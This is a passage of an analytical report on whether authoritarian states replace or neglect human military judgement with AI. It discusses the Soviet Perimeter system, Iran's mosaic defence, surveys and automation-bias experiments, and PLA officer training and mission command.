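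### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known case of an autocracy automating command is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not contact the leadership, it automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official who operated the system. Former Soviet officers said after the Cold War that Perimeter entered service in 1985 and worked in six steps.

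| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Switch the system on in a crisis | The leadership |
| Detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Sensors |
| Check for contact with the leadership | Automatic equipment |
| Release the authority to launch | Automatic equipment |
| Decide to launch | A small crew in a protected bunker |
| Send the launch order to the missiles | Rockets carrying radio transmitters |

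The machines therefore assessed whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were still in contact. Both were matters of prediction, though the stakes were enormous, and people kept the decision to fire. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but by these accounts the leadership did not adopt it.

How much judgement the crew had is uncertain. Its orders covered the situation in advance, and an officer who believed that Moscow had been destroyed would have been under great pressure to carry them out. But a person could still notice that the instrument readings made no sense. In September 1983 another Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

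Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The system was meant to act for leaders who might be dead, and it gave a few junior officers more power than any marshal held in peacetime. This is almost the reverse of the substitution claim, in which a living ruler takes power away from officers.

Distrust may still have influenced Perimeter's design. A government that fears decapitation can give its commanders standing permission to launch, as President Eisenhower did for some American commanders in the 1950s. Perimeter made such permission conditional, so officers still made the decision, but leaders had to trust them with it for a much shorter time. Suppose a crew with standing permission had a 0.1% chance each year of misusing it, or about 1% over ten years. If the system were active only during ten days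 of crisis in those ten years, and the crew were no more dangerous on those days than on others, the risk would fall to about 1 in 36,500.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a ruler could also want to automate nuclear launch to make a threat believable. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervened. Some respondents read that the launch would be automatic and others that people would control it. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the politicians nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

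The experiment measured British reactions, so it cannot show what a Russian president would prefer. It does identify a motive for automation unrelated to distrust of officers. A ruler who automates a threat wants his enemy to think he can no longer change his mind, and he could gain this advantage even if he trusted his generals completely.

### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran's rulers also feared decapitation, and they responded by relying on local commanders. Iranian planners had watched American forces break Iraq's central command in 2003 and topple Saddam Hussein within weeks. In the 2000s the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the political system and is separate from the regular army, reorganised itself into more than thirty provincial commands. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the corps from 2007, promoted the idea as "mosaic" defence. The concept gives each province its own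 troops, weapons and links to the Basij, a volunteer militia, so that it can continue fighting if it loses contact with Tehran.

This is hard to explain if autocrats always keep decisions away from officers. Iran's government has plenty of reason to fear a coup, and keeping two armies, as it does, is a classic form of coup-proofing. But it chose to rely on selection. The Revolutionary Guard Corps recruits and promotes people for their commitment to the political system, which lowers the risk that any one commander will turn against it.

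The division into provinces reduces the danger further. In the earlier example, a betrayal lost 1,000 points because one officer commanded everything. Suppose instead that 31 provincial commanders each carry a 2% risk of betrayal, but the others can quickly crush a lone rebel, so each betrayal loses only 5 points. The expected loss is then about 3 points, and the officers score 67 against the machine's 60. This assumes that the commanders do not conspire. If they did, the loss would rise steeply, which is one reason rulers who guard against coups discourage contact between units.

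The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 was the kind of attack this design was meant to survive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection allowed American forces to hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. A force that depended on a few headquarters would be especially vulnerable to such a campaign.

Iranian fire during the war is difficult to interpret as evidence of local judgement. A provincial unit that launches missiles after losing contact with Tehran may have chosen its own targets, or it may be working through a list it received before the war, in which case the centre made the judgement earlier. Observers abroad seldom see the orders, so they usually cannot tell which happened. Both kinds of delegation are also risky for the ruler, because a commander who cannot be reached may keep firing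 after the leadership wants a ceasefire, or hit a neighbour that it wants to keep neutral.

Iran shows that an autocracy can delegate to people when it selects and divides them carefully, but Iran's leaders might still accept better machines if they became available. A drone that can find its target without a radio link would suit a province cut off from the capital and add to the local commander's power.

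### What people in China and elsewhere would accept

A ruler who wanted machines to replace officers might face objections from the public. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Jungherr and his co-authors surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine places, about their attitudes to military AI. Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey also measured moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, again from 1 to 7.

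| Place | All six uses | Lethal system without human intervention | Moral opposition to lethal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.37 |
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 5.77 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 5.82 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 5.57 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 5.44 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 5.57 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 5.79 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 5.70 |

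Chinese respondents gave military AI the highest overall support and expressed the weakest moral opposition. Like respondents elsewhere, however, they supported the fully autonomous lethal system least of the six uses, rating it 4.98, while the other five scored between 5.40 and 5.52. They also tended to agree that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, with an average of 5.49. Many people evidently support the autonomous system and also hold this principle, perhaps because the system in the question was a defensive one that attacked enemy units.

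Jungherr and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between the averages, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The respondents were internet users on a commercial panel, and some in China may have hesitated to criticise their own army. In China, 6.6% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 28.5% in France, so the Chinese average includes many people who in France might have given no answer.

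Support for military AI varied mostly between individuals in the same country, and the best predictor of it was a belief that AI benefits society. Each point on that scale was associated with about 0.45 points more support. Chinese respondents scored 0.69 points higher than Americans on the benefits of AI, which would account for roughly 0.31 of the 0.51-point gap in overall support between the two countries. Taiwan, a democracy that faces the PLA, was the only place more favourable than China to the autonomous lethal system, so authoritarian rule is not needed to explain the Chinese result. The questions did not mention officers or rulers, and someone who welcomes a machine that destroys enemy units may still want a general to command it.

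## The claim that autocracies neglect human skill

A ruler who keeps his officers and gives them software still depends on how well they use it. Some Western analysts expect officers in authoritarian armies to use it badly. They reason that AI makes good human judgement more valuable and that authoritarian armies discourage it, so these armies will get less from the same machines than democratic ones. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy*, a commentary from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that China's PLA uses AI in place of the combat experience it lacks, and that top-down command will leave its officers unable to improvise when the algorithms fail. The commentary offers little evidence, but there is better work on parts of the argument.

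### When better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay start from the economics of complements. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Similarly, when machine learning makes prediction easier, armies will make more predictions and need more people to decide what to do about them. Earlier military technology followed the same pattern. Engines and long-range guns took over much of the moving and firing, and sensors and networks took over much of the observing. Each time, armies needed more people for other work, such as interpreting reports at larger headquarters.

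They think logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracies have already reduced that work to clear rules and good records. They think command suits machines less because it involves managing operations but also defining the mission and motivating troops, and they see little use for AI in those last two tasks. As judgement spreads down the ranks, even a corporal directing drones in a contested village has to understand the local politics, assess whether the data behind a prediction are sound, and perhaps reprogram the system when the enemy tries something new. In 2020 they asked whether the PLA had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make its AI work in wartime, but did not answer the question.

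Lindsay has since stressed less dramatic uses. In a 2026 radio interview, summarised in Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026), he said that decision-support systems "are where the real action is", meaning systems for intelligence analysis, administration and planning. If he is right, authoritarian armies may be at less of a disadvantage than the claim suggests, because an army with rigid habits could automate its administration as well as any other.

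Judgement does not always become more valuable as machines improve. Suppose a recognition system assesses 100 vehicles, half of them military. Hitting a military vehicle gains 1 point and hitting a civilian one loses 4, so firing is worthwhile only when the probability that a vehicle is military exceeds 80%. One officer keeps to this threshold, while another, under pressure to report results, fires at anything above 60%.

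| What the system reports | Fires above 80% | Fires above 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% for 50 vehicles, 30% for 50 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| 90% for 40 vehicles, 70% for 20, 0% for 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% for 50 vehicles, 0% for 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The careful officer's judgement helps most when the system is mediocre and adds nothing when it is perfect. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion therefore depends on prediction in war staying imperfect. They have good reason to expect this, because an enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well will change the problem, for example by switching to new tactics. The example also leaves out the larger decision of whether destroying the 50 military vehicles would help the campaign, which someone would still have to make even if a perfect system identified them.

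### What fear of a coup does to an army

The best account of why some authoritarian armies discourage judgement is *The Dictator's Army* (2015) by the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. She looked at how coup-proofing affects promotion, training, command and information. Where loyalty decides promotion, able officers learn not to stand out. A ruler who fears a coup also restricts training, especially large exercises, because units that practise moving together could use that skill to stage one. He keeps decisions at the top and makes commanders report through several competing channels. His officers therefore rarely practise making decisions.

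Talmadge compared North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war of 1980–88. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, feared his officers, who overthrew him in 1963. His army mostly fought poorly despite American weapons and advisers. North Vietnam was also a dictatorship, but its leaders had little reason to fear their officers and needed to win the war. They promoted officers who performed well, trained their troops hard and let commanders adapt, and their army fought much better.

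An autocrat can change his approach to military skill, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. After losing the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom and let selected units rehearse their attacks at length. Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in less than two days in April 1988. Iraq also had far more tanks than Iran and used chemical weapons, so better training was only part of the reason for the victory.

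Talmadge concludes that a ruler weakens his army if he fears a coup most, but lets it train properly if he fears a foreign army most. The claim that autocracies neglect human skill therefore applies only to rulers who fear their officers more than their enemies. In a 2011 statistical study of wars between 1967 and 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt also found that the side that did more than its opponent to guard against coups tended to fight less effectively.

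The closest precedent for AI is air defence, which Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle studied in 1996. Iraq had more modern equipment in 1991 than North Vietnam had used against American aircraft two decades earlier, but achieved much less with it. Biddle and Zirkle blamed this largely on poor relations between Iraq's rulers and its officers. This is only one comparison, and American aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, but it suggests that distrust between rulers and officers can keep a military from using good technology well.

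Talmadge's theory gives no clear prediction for China. Xi's purges show that he distrusts many senior officers, although he may worry more about corruption and disobedience than about a coup. But he is also preparing for a possible war with the United States over Taiwan, and that kind of foreign threat gives a ruler reason to train his army properly.

### The US Army's contrast

The US Army draws a much sharper line between Chinese and American ideas of decision-making. In a report on combat up to 2034, analysts at its Training and Doctrine Command call the difference a "dichotomy", according to Warrior Maven, an American defence news site. They write that China strongly favours the "science" of war, meaning calculation and automation, while the US Army emphasises the "art" and the decisions of the individual soldier. They accept that some tactical situations call for more science than art.

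The US Army has an interest in portraying its own soldiers as thinking and the enemy's as obeying machines. This contrast is useful to its analysts, who write about a likely enemy to prepare American soldiers, and to the Army as it competes with the other services for money. West Point, the Army's academy, also emphasises judgement, and its Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". PLA Daily's warnings are very similar, so official statements alone do not support the contrast.

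American practice makes the claim even less convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, complained that the department had used too little AI and wanted it throughout the workforce quickly. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how they used AI to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and put together strike packages. This does not show that American officers stopped exercising judgement, but a military that plans strikes this way also relies heavily on calculation.

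### Machines, numbers and a few good units

Authoritarian armies might need less skill if machines can do the work of the skilled people they lack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to find targets with 20 people, and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. An army short of experienced staff officers might gain more from such software than one that already has them. In the vehicle example, going from the mediocre system to the perfect one raises the careful officer's score by 50 points and the careless officer's by 75.

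But Maven replaced staff who found and passed on information, not the commander who decided what to attack. The 20 people who remained also had to notice when the software was wrong. An army that cut its staff to 20 without training them would probably miss more of the software's errors.

Numbers can also make up for skill. Lanchester's square law, a formula from 1916, applies to battles in which every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. It defines a force's strength as the average effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If an army's drone crews are half as effective as the enemy's, it needs about 141 drones to match 100, because 0.5 × 141² is roughly 100². China's factories could probably supply the extra 41 more easily than its academies could double the crews' skill. On a narrow front where few drones can fight at once, numbers count for less, and the army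 would need 200.

The formula is a simplification, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites South African researchers who seriously doubt that it applies to real battles. Gallitelli also discusses a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. Analysts who worked with such data found force ratios useful but also listed training, morale, cohesion and surprise among the factors that decide battles. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz thought superior numbers were the most common element in victory, if the commander concentrated them at the decisive point. Choosing that point takes judgement, so numbers can replace skilled crews more easily than skilled commanders.

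A ruler could also train only the people who need judgement most. Saddam did this when he prepared selected units to retake Faw, and Russia has concentrated talent in some of its drone units. AI may make this easier. If a few experts can set the thresholds and rules for thousands of weapons, the army needs fewer good decision-makers, and the ruler can choose them for loyalty as well as ability.

Training only a few elite units well has two weaknesses. The enemy will try to kill those units first, and a ruler who has not trained many others cannot replace them quickly. He may also fear the few people who control so many weapons, and restrict the officers whose skill he needs most. The approach therefore suits a short war, or a ruler who is fairly sure that his elite units are loyal.

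### Who trusts machines too much

Democracies also put too much faith in numbers and machines. During the Vietnam War, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his staff measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli describes how units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and cites a later survey in which only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. Crews had become used to relying on the automatic settings.

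People can also be too sceptical of machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and her co-authors write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting good advice from a machine, the opposite of automation bias.

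Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China they surveyed only people in cities. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they completed ten more in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

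Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of a change was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better at judging it.

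This pattern is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was often correct. The people who knew most about AI changed their answers even less often than those who knew nothing, but they may have just been more stubborn. Better evidence comes from the participants who did badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those who knew little about AI used its advice correctly about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew the most.

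Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their estimates for differences between countries but did not publish separate results for each. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Chinese or Russian participants trusted AI more than Americans did. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about the PLA, because the participants were civilians with no superior to fear if they rejected the machine's advice.

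In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
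| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not act on correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. The last row is harder to interpret because its totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

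Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, but acknowledge that they have not proved it. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimates take this into account. The cadets were all American, had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and took the test three years after the comparison group, which came from nine countries. One of the researchers works at West Point. If training does explain the difference, an authoritarian state could train its own cadets the same way.

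Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that armies have strong reasons to train operators against automation bias because they want their systems to work. This should also apply in China and Russia. But Western experiments cannot show whether an operator there who spots a bad recommendation will dare to reject it.

### What would count as under-investment

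An army under-invests in human skill only if moving some money or time from machines to people would make it fight better. Poorly trained officers are therefore not proof of neglect, because the army may have good reasons to spend its money on drones instead. Nobody can measure the effect of such a shift directly, but outsiders can look at four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Sign of under-investment | What outsiders can see | Main problem |
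|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money for new weapons but too few people able to use them | Broad budget categories | Budgets do not show the quality of training |
| Training hours | Few hours, or hours that repeat a script | Some exercises, estimates of flying time | A scripted hour counts the same as a realistic one |
| Freedom to decide | Officers need permission to change a plan | Little in peacetime, more from intercepted messages and prisoners in war | Practice may differ from the regulations |
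| Results in war | Worse results than a similar force with similar weapons | Losses, ground taken, captured equipment | Terrain, numbers and the enemy also matter |

Spending is the easiest of these to find, but a change in budget shares is easy to misread as a shift from people to machines. According to figures in China's 2019 defence white paper, spending on personnel, training and maintenance grew by about 73% between 2010 and 2017, before inflation. Its share of the defence budget still fell from about 67% to 59%, because the budget nearly doubled and the share for equipment rose from 33% to 41%. In 2015 Xi also announced a cut of 300,000 troops, which left more money for each remaining soldier.

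Training hours can mislead in a similar way. A brigade that trains for 200 hours knowing in advance where the enemy will appear may learn less about making decisions than one that trains for 100 hours against an opponent trying to win. The number of hours therefore matters less than whether units can lose an exercise and whether their commanders can admit it afterwards.

The claim is mostly about officers' freedom to decide. A useful test is how superiors treat an officer who departs from his orders for a good reason and fails. If they punish him, other officers will learn to follow the plan or the machine, regardless of the regulations. Outsiders rarely see such cases in peacetime.

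Results in war are the strongest evidence, but only a careful comparison can separate the effect of skill from other factors. The best comparison would be between units that have the same weapons and face the same enemy but give their officers different amounts of freedom. Russia's war in Ukraine may allow such comparisons. China has no recent war to study, so the best available evidence about the PLA is how it trains.

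## Whether China trains its officers to use judgement

The harshest published criticism of Chinese officers comes from the PLA's own newspapers. Since 2015 they have printed complaints about the "five incapables" (五个不会), a slogan for commanders who cannot do the basic work of command. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko 2019) traces the phrase through the Chinese press. Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, presented the paper as testimony to a US congressional commission.

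### The "five incapables"

The slogan stands for five things that "some" commanders cannot do. Software could help with some of them much more than others.

| What some commanders cannot do | What the task requires | What software could add |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the situation | Mostly prediction | A great deal, if the data are sound |
| Understand a superior's intention | Knowing what the superior values and why | Little beyond restating the order |
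| Settle the resolve | Judgement | Options, but no reason to prefer one |
| Deploy troops | Calculation, and a choice of where to accept risk | Most of the calculation |
| Deal with the unexpected | Judgement, usually in a hurry | Least, if nothing like it is in the training data |

PLA Daily printed the full sentence in October 2015. It includes a clause, omitted from Blasko's English version, saying that these commanders fail once they are away from their headquarters staff (离开了机关). The complaint is therefore partly that officers had let their staffs do the thinking and could not manage alone. A decision-support system that takes over the staff's work could leave such an officer just as dependent, though his results would look better until the system failed.

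Nobody is documented as having coined the phrase "five incapables". Xi has pressed the PLA to solve these problems, but that doesn't mean he coined the phrase. The earliest use Blasko cites is an August 2015 report in a Chinese soldiers' newspaper about an exercise called Joint Action 2015C. Other slogans of this type are linked to particular leaders. Chinese sources credit Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, with the "two incompatibles" of 2006, and Xi revived the "two inabilities" in 2013 from Deng Xiaoping. Blasko thinks senior leaders probably agree on such formulas after staff work.

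The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston counted 163 PLA Daily articles that used the phrase up to the end of 2018, or about 41 a year, the highest rate of the five slogans he tracked. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave the final decision to a human commander. Their methods differed, but PLA Daily seems to have complained that some commanders could not make decisions about as often as it insisted that commanders must make them.

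It is harder to establish whether the slogan is still in regular use. The Pentagon's 2023 report on China listed it among that year's slogans and linked it mainly to commanders at the operational level, who run campaigns, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The 2025 edition does not use the phrase where it discusses doctrine, wargaming and readiness. That is weak evidence that the PLA has dropped it, because the new edition concentrates on recent developments and does not repeat earlier background (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025).

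The complaint has persisted. In a 2024 essay, General Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's most senior officer, described weaknesses in military leadership and joint operations, according to The Washington Times (2025). *China's Military Self-Critique* (Herczegh, 2025) reports that a long PLA Daily article in November 2025 found "profound deficiencies" in how the services fight together.

These texts do not show how many commanders have the failings they criticise, since "some commanders" could mean a tenth of them or most of them. Once superiors rewarded units for finding problems, some units also reported the same old faults every year to look diligent, a habit that PLA Daily was calling the "problem show" by 2015. Blasko nevertheless takes the criticism seriously, because the PLA addresses it to its own troops and leaves it out of the white papers it writes for foreigners. The criticism also counts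 against the idea that China's leaders neglect human skill. In the summer of 2018 all four services held courses for senior officers on the "five incapables". A leadership that did not care whether its officers could make decisions would probably not have held these courses, though the army's lasted only six and a half days.

### Outside assessments

In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Heath (2025) goes further than the PLA's own critics, arguing that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and that preparing for war comes second. Asia Times' *Questioning China's ability to fight* (2025) lists the faults he found, including promotion for loyalty over merit, ideological training at the expense of realism, and centralised decisions that slow adaptation in battle.

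His most striking claim, reported in Asia Business Daily's *US Think Tank*, is that up to 40% of training time goes to political topics. At that share, a unit that trained for 1,000 hours a year would have 600 hours for combat skills, and halving the political share would add 200 hours, a third more, at almost no cost. But 40% is a maximum, and not all of this time is lost to fighting skills. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, a shorter version of his testimony, Blasko (2019) notes that units use their compulsory political sessions to study articles on operational shortcomings.

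*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) disputes Heath's view of the army's purpose. China has a separate force for crushing unrest, the People's Armed Police, which the Central Military Commission has controlled outright since 2018. The PLA's modernisation goals, such as paralysing an enemy's command network, would do little to help control a crowd in Beijing. Tirk's argument about the army's purpose is convincing, but it does not settle how well officers make decisions, since an army can sincerely prepare for war and still train its commanders badly.

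The Pentagon takes a position between the two. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says China is making steady progress towards being able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It also reports that senior Chinese leaders are well aware that their forces have not fought for decades, and never with their present equipment and organisation. Erickson (2025), in *Corruption, Cashiering, Continued Progress*, quotes a finding from the report's assessment of the purges that Admiral Miao Hua, who managed senior appointments for seven years, may have recommended officers in exchange for bribes. If he did, some officers were promoted for reasons other than skill or loyalty.

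*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), the most recent full assessment, draws on first-hand accounts from American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese personnel who have met Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. "Peace disease" is a Chinese phrase from the late 1980s for the slack habits of an army that does not expect to fight. Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports the study's conclusion that even PLA training lacks the "smell of gunpowder". Foreign sailors and pilots can judge how a Chinese crew handles a ship or a jet, but they rarely see how a Chinese brigade commander reaches a decision, so their accounts are better evidence of seamanship and flying than of command.

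### Whether Party committees leave room for mission command

PLA doctrine prescribes a model of mission command, in which officers can act without detailed orders, according to SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German study completed in May 2025. The same study describes Xi's concentration of power and insistence on strict Party discipline as running counter to this model. The American analyst Larry Wortzel asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether the Party's control system was too rigid for the PLA to adopt mission command.

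The PLA has combined committees with initiative before, despite the usual objection to shared authority. Blasko wrote in 2015, in War on the Rocks' *Ten Reasons Why China Will Have Trouble Fighting a Modern War*, that Western officers see the role of political officers as a breach of unity of command, the principle that one person commands all the forces working towards an aim. But in 1948, during the civil war, the general Su Yu argued against Mao Zedong's plan to send part of his army south across the Yangtze. Mao let him fight north of the river instead, where the Communists won the decisive Huaihai campaign that winter. Su persuaded his superiors before acting, which is less than mission command requires, but the Party's system did leave a field commander room to challenge Mao's plan.

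The greater obstacle to using judgement is probably the review afterwards. Suppose a battalion commander is ordered to cross a river by a bridge and finds it destroyed. He knows of a ford nearby and is 75% sure he can cross there in time, but the brigade's Party committee approved the bridge. PLA rules let him act in an emergency and report later. If the ford works, he gains a little credit, worth 1 point. If it fails, the committee may decide that he ignored the plan, which could end his career and is worth minus 10. If he waits for orders, nobody blames him, which is worth 0. Using the ford is in his interest only if he is more than 91% sure it will work, so he waits. If the penalty for an honest failure were only 2 points, the threshold would fall to 67% and he would cross.

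The Central Military Commission has tried to reduce that penalty. On 1 January 2019 it issued an opinion that distinguished deliberate violations from mistakes officers make while taking the initiative, and suggested that honest mistakes should not hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Blasko thought the policy could speed the growth of a competent officer corps if superiors applied it fairly. The opinion is the best evidence that Chinese leaders understand the problem. Since then Xi has removed many senior officers, and those who served under them may not trust a promise of leniency. No published series of cases shows how Party committees have treated officers who departed from a plan and failed.

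Below the committee, the army's reorganisation gives junior commanders more to decide. Its new combined-arms battalions can include troops from up to ten branches, such as infantry, armour, artillery and air defence, and have a small staff to help the commander. Blasko found that many battalion commanders did not know how to use this staff and kept running a "one-man show", and that brigades were writing their own rules on how much authority battalion staff officers should have. The PLA gave officers this responsibility before training them to use it. Blasko's evidence is from 2016 to 2019, and battalions have had several years of practice since.

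### Opponents who try to win

The best peacetime test of judgement is an opponent who is free to do something unexpected. The PLA has professional "blue forces" that play the enemy, like the American army's opposing force in the Californian desert. In the summer of 2014, seven visiting brigades fought the resident blue force at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia, and six lost. PLA planners cannot have designed these exercises merely to flatter commanders. In 2018 a battalion with China's newest tanks also lost an exercise, and its commander admitted that he and his men had studied only the older models.

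According to the Pentagon, blue forces now try to copy the equipment, organisation, rules and tactics of the US military. This makes exercises more useful for learning about one enemy, but perhaps less useful for practising how to respond to surprise if the blue commander has to follow the description of American behaviour in Chinese manuals.

Tirk adds that the PLA trains against real foreign forces, which Chinese officers call "using the enemy to train the troops" (拿敌练兵). The large exercises around Taiwan and the encounters in the South China Sea expose commanders to complicated joint operations while a real opponent watches and reacts. Tirk acknowledges that these exercises and encounters are partly scripted. A captain who shadows a Taiwanese frigate also has orders not to start a war, so he practises restraint and coordination more than the decisions he would face in combat.

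Joint training, in which the services practise together, seems to be the weak point. *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025), by the American research firm Exovera, found very few Chinese articles on it and took this as a sign that little of it takes place, though the PLA may also keep its most important joint training out of the press. Exovera's companion survey, *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025), has a more telling result. Articles about squads, platoons, companies and battalions described the same problems that the PLA has had for years. Each explained how one unit had "solved" its problem, but none mentioned any change to service-wide regulations. An army that learns this way has to solve the same problem again in every brigade, even if its exercises are realistic.

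### Sergeants, graduates and academies

Judgement in battle also depends on non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the long-serving sergeants who lead squads, operate equipment and, in the new battalions, serve on the staff. Marcus Clay and Dennis Blasko estimated in 2020 that the PLA had roughly 850,000 NCOs, compared with about 450,000 officers and 700,000 conscripts. In March 2022 the Central Military Commission issued new regulations on NCO careers. When Blasko wrote, most battalion staff officers and NCOs had no experience in their new jobs and were learning them at work.

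The PLA has also tried to limit the disruption from turnover among conscripts, who serve two years. When it took recruits once a year, half of its conscripts left at the same time. Since 2021 it has taken recruits twice a year, so about a quarter leave every six months and squads always contain some trained soldiers. In July 2025, Exovera still found turnover among the causes of trouble in small units.

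China's 2021 Military Service Law allows the PLA to conscript university graduates up to the age of 24 and people with postgraduate degrees up to 26, while the normal limit is 22. Since 2017 the PLA has also recruited more specialists as uniformed contract civilians, who sign for three to five years at a time and, according to War on the Rocks, may serve until they are 50. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* cites a January 2025 RAND report by Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger, which found that the PLA still had difficulty attracting the best talent, particularly from leading universities.

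In May 2025 the defence ministry announced three new institutions. One, for the army's combat branches, combines its academies for armour and for artillery and air defence. The others are engineering universities for the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks, and the Joint Logistics Support Force. Military academies have also added courses in unmanned systems and AI. These reforms should produce officers who can keep a network running under attack or maintain a swarm of drones, but they do not teach officers when to abandon a plan. The PLA does need the technical skills. In 2016 a researcher at one of its academies complained that the PLA had some of the world's best weapons but too few soldiers able to use them.

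Training for high command comes closer to teaching judgement. After the PLA issued its new outline for joint operations in November 2020, the National Defence University rewrote its course for joint commanders. In at least one version, officers command three scenario-based operations in the role of a theatre commander, who would run a war in one region of China. Three operations are not much practice, but the role makes officers choose between aims and accept losses, which few other jobs in a peacetime army require.

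The doctrine behind the course changes slowly. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999, so for 21 years officers trained under texts that predated most of their equipment, and PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn. An officer whose manual is older than his weapons has to rely more on his own judgement, but he also takes a greater risk if he departs from the manual.

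### Training with AI and for AI

AI can generate the situation in an exercise, play the opponent, and score the officer's performance. Chinese developers are working on all three.

Generated scenarios are the easiest to produce. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios, with different terrain and forces, in 48 seconds. An instructor could pick the most instructive ones, and officers could no longer rely on memorising last year's exercise. But the scenarios will all share any feature the designers did not think to vary. For example, if officers can reach their superiors by radio in every generated battle, they will not practise losing contact.

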